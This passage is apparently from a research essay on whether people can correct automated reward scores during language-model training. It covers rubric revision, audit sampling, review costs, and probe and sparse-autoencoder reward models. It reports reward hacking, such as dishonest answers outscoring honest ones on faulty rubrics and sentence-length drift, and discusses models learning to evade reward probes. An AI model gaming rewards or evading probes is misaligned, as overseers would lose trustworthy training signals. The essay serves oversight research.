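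The revised rubrics led to better results than fixed ones. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters that initially scored 35.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 22.7 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Training with the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues raised these scores to 37.6% and 31.2. When AMARIS kept revising a separate rubric for each prompt, the scores reached 41.6% and 36.0. The stated margins of error cover repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The model that analyses the answers can receive reference answers, which would make faults easier to find than in tasks without them.

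Nobody corrected anything by hand in these experiments, but a person could practically step in when the system changes a rubric. When all prompts share one rubric, it can change at most once per training step, and there were at most 400 steps. Each change comes with a record of the edits, the evidence consulted and the reasons. A reviewer could read 400 such records and approve, reject or reword the changes, but could not feasibly read every verdict. Each decision would also apply to all later answers.

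The reviewer would depend on language models to notice that something was wrong, which may be a weak point. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that current AI research agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks.

### Expert writing as the correction

Li and colleagues also tried to correct rubrics without human review. They noticed that language-model judges undervalue expert prose. When the judges compared a section of a good scientific paper with a model's attempt at the same section, they preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used rubrics that a language model had written, they scored the model's version higher every time.

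The rubrics were mostly checklists of what the paper contained, so they favoured sections that crammed in material from the whole paper and penalised human authors for leaving details out on purpose. Overriding verdicts would not have helped much, because when a criterion requires a result the author left out, the judge is right to mark it as unmet.

RL-XAR changes the instructions for writing rubrics. A language model is given the cases in which the rubrics rank a model's section above an expert's, and it revises the instructions to reverse the ranking based on quality rather than superficial signs of human authorship. In a small trial on papers outside the training set, expert sections scored 4.2 points below the model's before any revisions and 2.76 points above them after five.

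Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics. They generated a second set aimed at the weaknesses that remained, trained again using both sets, and kept a third set for testing. On a scale where the human original scores 10, the results were:

| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
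| After training on both sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round of training, the model scored higher than human authors on the rubrics it had trained on. However, its score on the second set fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0, and its score on the third did not improve. An overseer who looked only at the training reward would have seen steady progress. The drop is partly explained by the second rubrics being designed to expose this model's faults, but the untrained model scored higher on the same rubrics, so training seems to have made those faults worse.

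The improvement from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set is more convincing, because the model never trained on those rubrics and they target its remaining weaknesses. In a blind comparison of sections from their own papers, Li and colleagues also preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. For story continuations, they preferred it 19 times out of 20. These tests are small and the researchers were the judges, but the margins are large.

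The story experiment also shows that a quality can drift when no criterion covers it. Human writers averaged 17 words per sentence, and the untrained model averaged 13. After training, the model averaged 27, while its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Li and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a score that a program computed from features such as sentence length and paragraphing. The average fell to about 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. An overseer with access only to the rubric scores could not have made this correction, because none of them measured sentence length.

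In RL-XAR, experts contribute finished texts and never have to read a training output or enter a number. This works for qualities that are visible in good writing. It would probably work less well for honesty, because a prize-winning novel or a published paper does not show how a language model should behave when it is unsure of a fact.

### When the verdict is right and the criterion is wrong

Studies of rubric-based training have found two faults that a model can exploit, and overrides can repair only one. Mahmoud and colleagues, and Fan and Yoon, found judges that marked criteria as met when they were not. A careful reviewer can reverse those verdicts. The other fault, which Shen and colleagues' results also suggested, is a criterion that rewards the wrong thing even when the judge applies it correctly.

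*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined faulty criteria in tasks that demand a firm conclusion from evidence that cannot support one. In one task, the documents reported no trials of ivermectin for preventing Covid-19 infection and only very uncertain evidence on its effects in hospital patients, yet the task required a single probability that it prevents these outcomes. The honest response is to say that the documents do not support an estimate.

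A language model wrote a rubric for this task that gave 20 of 100 points for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials means no chance. An answer that followed the rubric scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36. A human reviewer who checked the verdicts against the wording of the rubric would have found little to correct. Deleting the faulty criterion would not have fixed the rubric, because another 30 points went to answers that gave a single percentage and expressed no doubt.

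Qin and colleagues had eleven language models write rubrics for 150 tasks of this kind. A strong model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. A dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one in 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. Adding explicit safety guidance to the request for a rubric did not solve the problem. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the rate was at least 36% for every model. Rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited on these 45 tasks, so adequate criteria were possible.

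These percentages depend heavily on how dishonest answers are identified. Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the setup of the model that judged whether an answer was dishonest. Depending on the setup, the model counted 15, 34 or 30 of the 45 cases as successful exploits. Measurements of how often reviewers need to step in have the same problem, since the number of errors found depends on the standard used.

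The study did not train a model. Its attacking model could read the rubric, which a model in training normally cannot. But a model in training gets many thousands of attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The rates therefore can't predict how often a model in training would find the same loopholes. They do suggest that a reviewer of factor scores needs permission to report a bad criterion and a way to stop it from affecting training until someone has rewritten it.

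### Scores taken from a model's internal activations

A scorer can be a probe instead of a judge that reads the answer and states a verdict. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model as it processes text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check the facts.

Their aim was to reduce false claims by the model Gemma-3-12B. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then estimate whether the retraction or correction solved the problem. The reward for this response is a product:

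reward = legibility × substance × probe score,

where a language model judges whether the response is readable and on topic.

Unlike in a weighted sum, the effect of overriding the probe score here depends on the other two scores. If legibility is 0.9 and substance is 0.5, lowering the probe score from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces the reward by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315. If legibility or substance is zero, changing the probe score does not change the reward.

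A person could also correct the probes' training labels and retrain the probes, which would change every later score. Prasad and colleagues report that their probes are well calibrated, so claims with a predicted 60% chance of being false are false about 60% of the time. Ranking claims by uncertainty requires this calibration, which a confidently wrong judge lacks. They suggest sending cases to a more expensive checker when a probe is unsure, and a human reviewer could be that checker. The calibration should be measured again during training, though, because training favours responses that the probes score highly.

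False claims fell by 58%, but most of the reduction came from checking the model's text as it wrote. Inserting retractions and corrections into the text made the model more careful in what followed, which accounted for 35 percentage points, and the claims that these insertions corrected accounted for another 13. Training made the model itself 10% less prone to false claims, which is the more relevant figure for the reward's effect on what a model learns. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it did not achieve this by saying less.

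Training against a probe could teach a model to hide the signals the probe reads. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not change. They found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes, but they note that it might with more training. Human overrides of single scores would be a poor defence against evasion, because successful evasion produces scores that look normal.

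### Editing the weights of hidden features

Reward models with a single output can also have parts that a person can edit. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, present one called SARM. A sparse autoencoder translates a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, SARM has 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them are active for any one answer. The reward is again a weighted sum,

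r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M,

where z_i is how strongly feature i is active and w_i is its weight.

GPT-4o names each feature afterwards by describing what the texts that activate it have in common. It described one feature as "ethical considerations" and another as "calculations and programming". This avoids having to label every answer on several qualities, but the name is a guess about what the feature measures, whereas a reward factor starts from a definition.

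Changing a feature's weight is more practical than overriding its activation, which would make little sense because nobody knows how strongly "ethical considerations" should be active in a particular answer. If a person changes w_i by d, the reward of each answer changes by z_i d, so answers in which the feature is inactive are unaffected. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety-related features, rewards on the targeted data shifted substantially in the expected direction, and rewards on the original data hardly changed.

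This test concerns the rewards themselves, not whether a language model trained on the edited rewards would behave more safely. The best evidence on that so far comes from Gaebler and colleagues, whose models became less sensitive to users' opinions after a change to the weight on sycophancy, a factor with a written definition. Editing the weight on a feature named by GPT-4o is riskier, because the feature may also respond to texts that its description doesn't cover.

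### Why a large contribution can have a small effect

An overseer who wants to know why a reward model gave a high score may look for the internal parts that contributed most. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether those parts also matter most in two reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, each with 32 layers and two components per layer.

In both models, the last step computes the reward as a linear function of the sum of all the components' outputs, so the reward can be split exactly into one contribution per component. This is called attribution. To measure actual effects, Nadaf used activation patching. He replaced a component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one, reran the rest of the model and recorded how much the reward changed.

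The two rankings did not match. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the average correlation was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one example, replacing a last-layer component that contributed 5.60 to the reward had almost no effect, while replacing a first-layer component with an unremarkable contribution changed the reward by 30.31.

The contribution attributed to a component can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose component A adds 1 to the reward, and component B reads A's output and adds three times as much. Attribution gives 1 to A and 3 to B. Removing B lowers the reward by 3, but removing A lowers it by 4, because B's output depends on A's. Later parts of a network may also compensate for a removed component, which would make the effect of removing it smaller than its contribution.

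The evidence is thin, as Nadaf acknowledges. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, with three pairs per model. For ArmoRM, the software averages the 19 factor directions by default, although the real model weights them differently for each prompt. Even so, the general point is sound. An overseer cannot work out which internal parts to edit just from an explanation that names the parts behind an honesty score.

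Factor scores in a plain weighted sum do not have this problem. Only the sum uses them, so setting a score to zero lowers the reward by exactly that score's contribution, w_k c_k. The same is true of SARM's features, because Zhang and colleagues removed all the layers that would have followed them. ArmoRM's verbosity score is an exception because it also alters the other scores, so an overseer has to change it and recompute the reward to learn its effect.

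## What correction costs and whether it scales to frontier training

Overrides with a perfectly predictable effect are still worth little if people can make only a few of them. The working time that a review takes is

hours = N × q × (t_read + K × t_score),

where N is the number of outputs in the training run, q is the share that people review, t_read is the time to read one output, K is the number of factors they check on it, and t_score is the time per factor. Multiplying the hours by hourly pay gives the cost.

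### From an assumed run to published ones

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, the model being trained writes 16 answers to each of 512 prompts per step, or 8.192 million answers in total. Scoring each answer on ten factors produces 81.92 million scores. If checking a score takes 30 seconds, including reading the answer, checking them all takes about 683,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 380 people. Checking a 1% sample takes about 6,800 hours. At an assumed $30 an hour, the full review costs about $20 million and the sample about $205,000.

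Open training reports show how large real runs are. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the main reinforcement learning stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, lasted 120 steps. Each step used 512 prompts with 16 answers each, for a total of about 983,000 answers. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of training on mathematics, used 544 rounds of 4,096 answers. Smaller projects used far fewer answers. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a web-search agent for 100 steps with 16 questions and eight attempts at each, and *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) trained a report-writing system for 50 steps with eight queries and four reports per query.

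| Run | Outputs | Hours to check all | Hours to check 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentCPM-Report* | 1,600 | 133 | 1.3 |
| *Glasseek* | 12,800 | 1,067 | 11 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, main stage | 983,040 | 81,920 | 819 |
| *Stale but Stable* | 2,228,224 | 185,685 | 1,857 |
| Assumed example | 8,192,000 | 682,667 | 6,827 |

The hours again assume ten factors at 30 seconds each, or five minutes per output. Published annotation times vary too widely to settle on one figure. Annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment needed 54 seconds to mark all the themes in a short excerpt. At that speed, people could check NVIDIA's 983,000 answers in about 14,700 hours. Checking only factuality, at ten minutes per answer, would take them about 164,000 hours.

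Many of these outputs have no factor scores to correct. In *Stale but Stable*, a rule-based program grades the math answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on 21 kinds of task at once, and only some of the rewards, such as those for following complex instructions, come from a rubric. If a fifth of the answers in NVIDIA's later run had rubric scores, a 1% sample of those would take about 160 hours. Leading companies probably train for longer than these open projects, but their runs must also include many answers that a program can check.

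### What the automatic scores cost

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present software that uses language-model judges to score answers against rubrics. They demonstrated it by training a model with four billion parameters for 50 steps, using 32 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and an average of 7.44 criteria per answer. This required about 95,000 verdicts from the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which cost about $12 in total.

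One dollar therefore bought about 8,000 verdicts. A person who earns $30 an hour and takes 30 seconds per verdict gives four per dollar, so human verdicts cost 2,000 times as much. Having people judge the whole run would have taken about 790 hours and cost almost $24,000.

The cheap verdicts contain errors that more spending on the same judge does not remove. In a separate test on 100 chatbot conversations, the judge marked 11 of 28 factually inaccurate answers as accurate. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so the error rate may differ on real conversations. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran the judge three or five times per criterion and combined the verdicts, its agreement with the reference labels rose by at most 1.1 percentage points. Adding judges from two other model families lowered agreement. Human checks may be worth paying for on errors that a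 judge makes consistently, because rerunning the judge would repeat them.

Whether human review is expensive also depends on what the rest of the run costs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* puts the cost of renting computers for one full run at $120 to $140, which would pay for a little over four hours of review, or roughly 500 scores. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports training on 480 graphics processors, with each step taking about 1,500 seconds. At an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour, a step costs $500. Checking ten factors on all 4,096 answers in a step would cost about $10,000 in wages, but checking 1% of the scores would cost about $100. The wages for checking a small sample are therefore affordable in large runs. Output length and how quickly corrections must arrive are harder limits.

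### When the output is two hours of work

Language models increasingly learn from long tasks in which they use tools, edit files and search the web. For one stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained a specialised copy of the model on terminal, software and search tasks, with 1,024 attempts per step and up to two hours per attempt. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), software tasks also come in batches of 1,024, and each attempt can run to 196,608 tokens.

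A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so an attempt of the maximum length has roughly 147,000 words. At an assumed 240 words per minute, reading it takes about ten hours. The small search agents had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which a person could read in about 26 minutes. Most attempts end well below the limit, and a reviewer can skim some of the tool output, but code takes longer to follow than prose.

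A thousand hours of review covers 12,000 short answers at five minutes each, but only 500 agent logs at two hours each. Reviewers have to read the whole log rather than just the final message, because an honesty score may depend on whether the model ran the test it says it ran, and the evidence for that is somewhere in the log.

Software tasks usually take their reward from automatic tests, so there may be no factor score for a person to override. A program can still pass its tests for the wrong reason, and finding such errors requires someone to read what the agent did. Yang and colleagues expect direct human evaluation to become more costly as reasoning traces lengthen. They also say that once tasks approach expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors at all.

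### Corrections that arrive too late

INTELLECT-3's training produced 4,096 answers every 25 minutes. Checking ten factors on each answer at that pace would take about 820 people working at the same time. Checking a 1% sample would take only eight people at a time, but training continues through the night, so developers would have to hire at least 25 to cover all three shifts.

Each correction also has a deadline. To keep their processors busy, many systems generate new answers while still training on earlier ones, and they limit how far the answers may lag behind the current model. INTELLECT-3 discarded answers more than eight steps old, which leaves about 3 hours and 20 minutes for a review. The limit for Nemotron 3 Super was one step. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) lists limits between two and eight model versions for its five runs, some of which drop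 groups of answers that arrive late. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), ordinary training steps for two software agents averaged 27 and 39 minutes, so a one-step limit would give a reviewer about that long to read a log and correct its score.

In group-based training, one pending score delays a whole group, because the advantages of all the answers depend on the group's mean reward. The way developers draw their sample therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that each group has 16 answers with ten factor scores each. If developers pick 1% of the scores at random, about 80% of the groups contain at least one score that is waiting for a person:

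1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.80.

If people check all ten scores for 1% of the answers, the share falls to 15%. If they check whole groups instead, the share is 1% for the same number of checks.

Developers could stop training until the corrections arrive, but with INTELLECT-3's 480 processors this would waste $1,200 an hour at the price assumed above. They could also set the reviewed groups aside and train on them later. The model will have changed by then, so the training algorithm has to reweight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that wrote it. INTELLECT-3's training run ignored the whole answer if this ratio fell below 0.00001 for any of its tokens, so a correct override that comes too late may have no effect.

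Dropping late groups would remove difficult answers from training most often, since those probably take the longest to check. The model would then learn mainly from answers that people can judge quickly.

Persistent corrections have no such deadline, because developers can still train the scorer on a label that arrives a day too late to use as an override.

### Making each correction count for more

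Besides uncertainty and weight, disagreement between judges can indicate which scores people should check. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges score reports by three research systems, the judges agreed on 78.5% of the criteria. At the same rate, sending people only the disagreements would have cut human review in the demonstration run from 790 hours to 170.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend human review where judges disagree. The judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis but only about 15% of those about depth or listing the required items. Reviewers would therefore mostly get the harder questions, but they would never see a mistake that both judges made.

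Training the scorer on the reviewers' labels can help far more. One test in *Autorubric* uses 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions. Human graders had marked the answers against 27 criteria, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 78.0% of their verdicts. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, reached 86.8% after an earlier team trained it on about 80% of the answers.

The training share contains about 6,700 human verdicts, or 56 hours of work at 30 seconds each. If people had entered the same verdicts as overrides of Gemini's scores, they would have corrected about 1,480 errors. The trained scorer makes 8.8 fewer errors per 100 verdicts, so it would avoid more errors than that after about 17,000 further verdicts, less than a fifth of the number in the small demonstration run. However, this comparison overstates the benefit of retraining, because the test answers came from the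 same four exam questions as the training answers. A reward's scorer constantly has to handle new prompts, often with new criteria.

Developers can also put a few human-graded answers into the judge's instructions. With five such examples, Gemini's agreement on the chemistry answers rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of 819 verdicts and made 32 others wrong. On the chatbot conversations, examples improved two judges slightly and made a third worse, so developers would have to test the effect on their own criteria.

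### A memory that reapplies corrections

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, found a way to reuse corrections without retraining. Their Concept Bottleneck Memory Model stores two things whenever a person corrects an image's concepts: the correction itself and an encoding of the image, which is the list of numbers that the concept predictor computes just before its final layer. For a new image x, it looks up the stored image x′ with the most similar encoding e and reapplies that correction if

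‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ t.

To set the threshold t, they look for the largest value at which reapplied corrections do not lower the accuracy of the final answer.

They tested the memory with simulated corrections on birds and handwritten digits. In the digit tasks, the concepts represent which digit an image shows, and the answer is whether that digit is odd or even.

| Test | Accuracy without memory | With memory | After fine-tuning on the same data | Mistakes the memory did not address |
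|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, distorted photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% | 87% |
| Digits, one of them rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 64% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% | 73% |

On the bird photographs where the memory reapplied a correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. This was an easy test, however, because the memory held corrections for undistorted copies of the same photographs. It also left most mistakes unchanged, partly because Steinmann and colleagues designed it to avoid unnecessary changes. Fine-tuning did better than the memory in two of the three tests.

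The memory depends on mistakes that resemble one another. On an ordinary set of digits, where the classifier was 97.7% accurate, its few remaining errors were isolated and the memory never reapplied a correction. LLM judges seem better suited to the method in this respect, since Mahmoud and colleagues found the same few faults thousands of times. But answers with the same fault need not have similar encodings. A scorer may also encode an answer that cites a real study almost identically to one that cites an invented study, even though the right factuality score for one would be wrong for the other.

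Even a low rate of unnecessary corrections can be too high if the scorer is good. In the bird test, the memory reapplied corrections to 13% of the classifier's mistakes and to 0.84% of the photographs it already had right. If the same rates held for a scorer that is wrong on 2% of answers, about three-quarters of the reapplied corrections would go to answers that needed none. Some of these corrections would do no harm, because the stored value would match the existing score.

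The memory also reapplies wrong corrections. Suppose reviewers store 1,000 corrections, 5% of them are wrong, and each correction matches 200 later answers. The 50 wrong corrections then produce 10,000 wrong values. The share of wrong values is still 5%, but each mistake now biases 200 similar answers in the same direction. If a stored value is too high, the model being trained will write more answers of that kind, and the memory will reapply the value more often.

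Steinmann and colleagues assume that people give correct feedback, but they warn that a malicious user could add wrong corrections. They point out that developers can inspect the memory of corrections and delete a bad entry, whereas they can't easily undo a single correction in a fine-tuned model. If the memory is used to correct a reward, it would also be sensible to require a second reviewer before storing a correction and to let old entries expire as the model's answers change.

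The memory can also flag images that resemble several stored mistakes, so that people can check them. On the birds, correcting the flagged photographs achieved 76% of the largest possible improvement, compared with 70% for photographs chosen using the classifier's confidence and 34% for photographs chosen at random. On the ordinary digits, correcting the flagged images achieved only 6%, compared with 58% for images chosen using the classifier's confidence. Developers could use both signals. When Steinmann and colleagues combined them, they detected mistakes about as well as with the better signal alone.

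### What a random audit can find

An audit checks a random sample to learn how the scorer behaves, without trying to correct every error. If a fraction p of all scores have a certain fault, the number of random checks that gives a 95% chance of including at least one case is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

| How common the fault is | Checks needed | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.5 |
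| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 250 |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the run. If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 scores, about 3,000 checks are likely to find a case of it, whether the run has a hundred thousand scores or the 82 million of the assumed example. In the larger run, the fault would affect 82,000 scores. That is too many for people to override, but a single case may be enough to identify the fault and change the scorer.

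These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault on sight. In Bogani and colleagues' sparrow study, people changed a third of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. At these rates, an audit for a 1-in-1,000 fault would need about 9,000 checks and produce around 450 false alarms that somebody would have to re-examine.

The sample should come from many different prompts, because 16 answers to one prompt may all contain the same error. Audits should also be repeated, because the scorer's error rate can rise during training. Ten audits of 3,000 checks each, spread over the run, would take 250 hours.

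Estimating how often the scorer errs takes less work than finding rare faults. If its error rate is near 10%, about 860 checks, or seven hours of work, will usually measure it to within two percentage points. Developers need that estimate to decide whether human overrides are likely to improve the scores.

### Other uses for the same hours

Suppose the scorer in the assumed run is wrong on 5% of its 81.92 million scores, and a team has 100 hours of reviewer time, enough for 12,000 checks. Random checks would find about 600 of the roughly 4.1 million errors. If the team could pick scores that were wrong 40% of the time, and its reviewers were never wrong, it would correct about 4,800.

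If the team instead spends those hours improving the scorer and finishes a tenth of the way through the run, 3.7 million errors are still to come. Preventing 0.13% of them would match the 4,800 overrides, and almost any useful change to a definition, a weight or the scorer's training would prevent more than that.

In a small run, random checks can correct most of the errors. With ten factors per report, the *AgentCPM-Report* run would have 16,000 scores, of which 800 would be wrong at the same error rate. The 12,000 random checks would correct about 600 of them. An improvement made after a tenth of the run would have to prevent 83% of the remaining errors to do as well. Thirty seconds per score is optimistic for a long report, but even at 15 minutes per report, people could read all 1,600 reports in 400 hours. The run took about four days, so 13 people working eight hours a day could keep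 up with it.

An error count also doesn't show how much each error matters. If an answer with dangerous instructions gets a high harmlessness score, stopping that reward immediately may matter more than correcting a thousand readability scores. In a long training run, overrides seem most useful for rare, serious cases like this, especially if developers hold back the answer's group until someone has checked it.

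Reviewing the rubric changes that a system such as AMARIS proposes would also fit the budget. At five minutes each, 400 changes would take 33 hours, which leaves time to audit for faults the system misses.

Reviewers can also evaluate the trained model instead of checking the training scores. In Rao and Callison-Burch's demonstration, the average score on 81 separate prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The automatic judge's scores showed this decline without human review. But when Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain at step 25 was only 0.023 and no longer statistically significant, so they could not be sure the training had helped. A person could check all the criteria for those 81 answers in about five hours. Doing this at ten points during training would take about 50 hours, compared with 790 hours to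 check every training score.

### Whether assistants can make review scale

The best argument that human correction can keep up with larger training runs is that the number of checks in an audit does not grow with the number of answers. Spending on computers does, so review could become a smaller part of the total cost. The audit helps only if developers then change the scorer.

The main argument against human correction scaling to frontier training is that each check takes more and more work. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 checks take 25 hours. If each check requires two hours of reading an agent's log, the same 3,000 take 6,000 hours, and there may be too few reviewers with the necessary expertise, whatever the pay.

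Language models could shorten this work by pointing reviewers to suspicious passages, looking up sources or summarising a log. Suppose a scorer gets 200 of 10,000 scores wrong, and an assistant flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct scores. Reviewers would get 650 flagged scores, 160 of them wrong. At 30 seconds each, checking these would take about five and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000.

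The other 40 errors never reach a person. If the assistant is similar to the scorer, these will tend to be errors that both models miss, and training can make them more common because nothing corrects them. The number of flags may even fall as these errors increase, which would look like progress. An assistant from a different model family might miss fewer of the same errors, but Rao and Callison-Burch's experience with mixed panels shows that adding a different model does not guarantee better judgements.

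The assistant can also influence the people who use it, as a model's suggestions influenced the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study. Rao and Callison-Burch have their judges explain every verdict, but caution that these explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and can't replace human review. Quotations from the log are easier to check, but readers can't tell from them what the assistant left out.

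People have to check some of the unflagged scores without the assistant's help to find out what it misses. In the example, 40 of the 9,350 unflagged scores are wrong, so about 700 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. These checks add about six hours of work for short answers, but 7,000 hours for agent logs that take ten hours each to read.

Developers could instead plant known faults in a set of logs and count how many the assistant flags. Nobody then has to read each log in full, so the test takes little enough work to repeat throughout training. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about, and the model being trained may find others.
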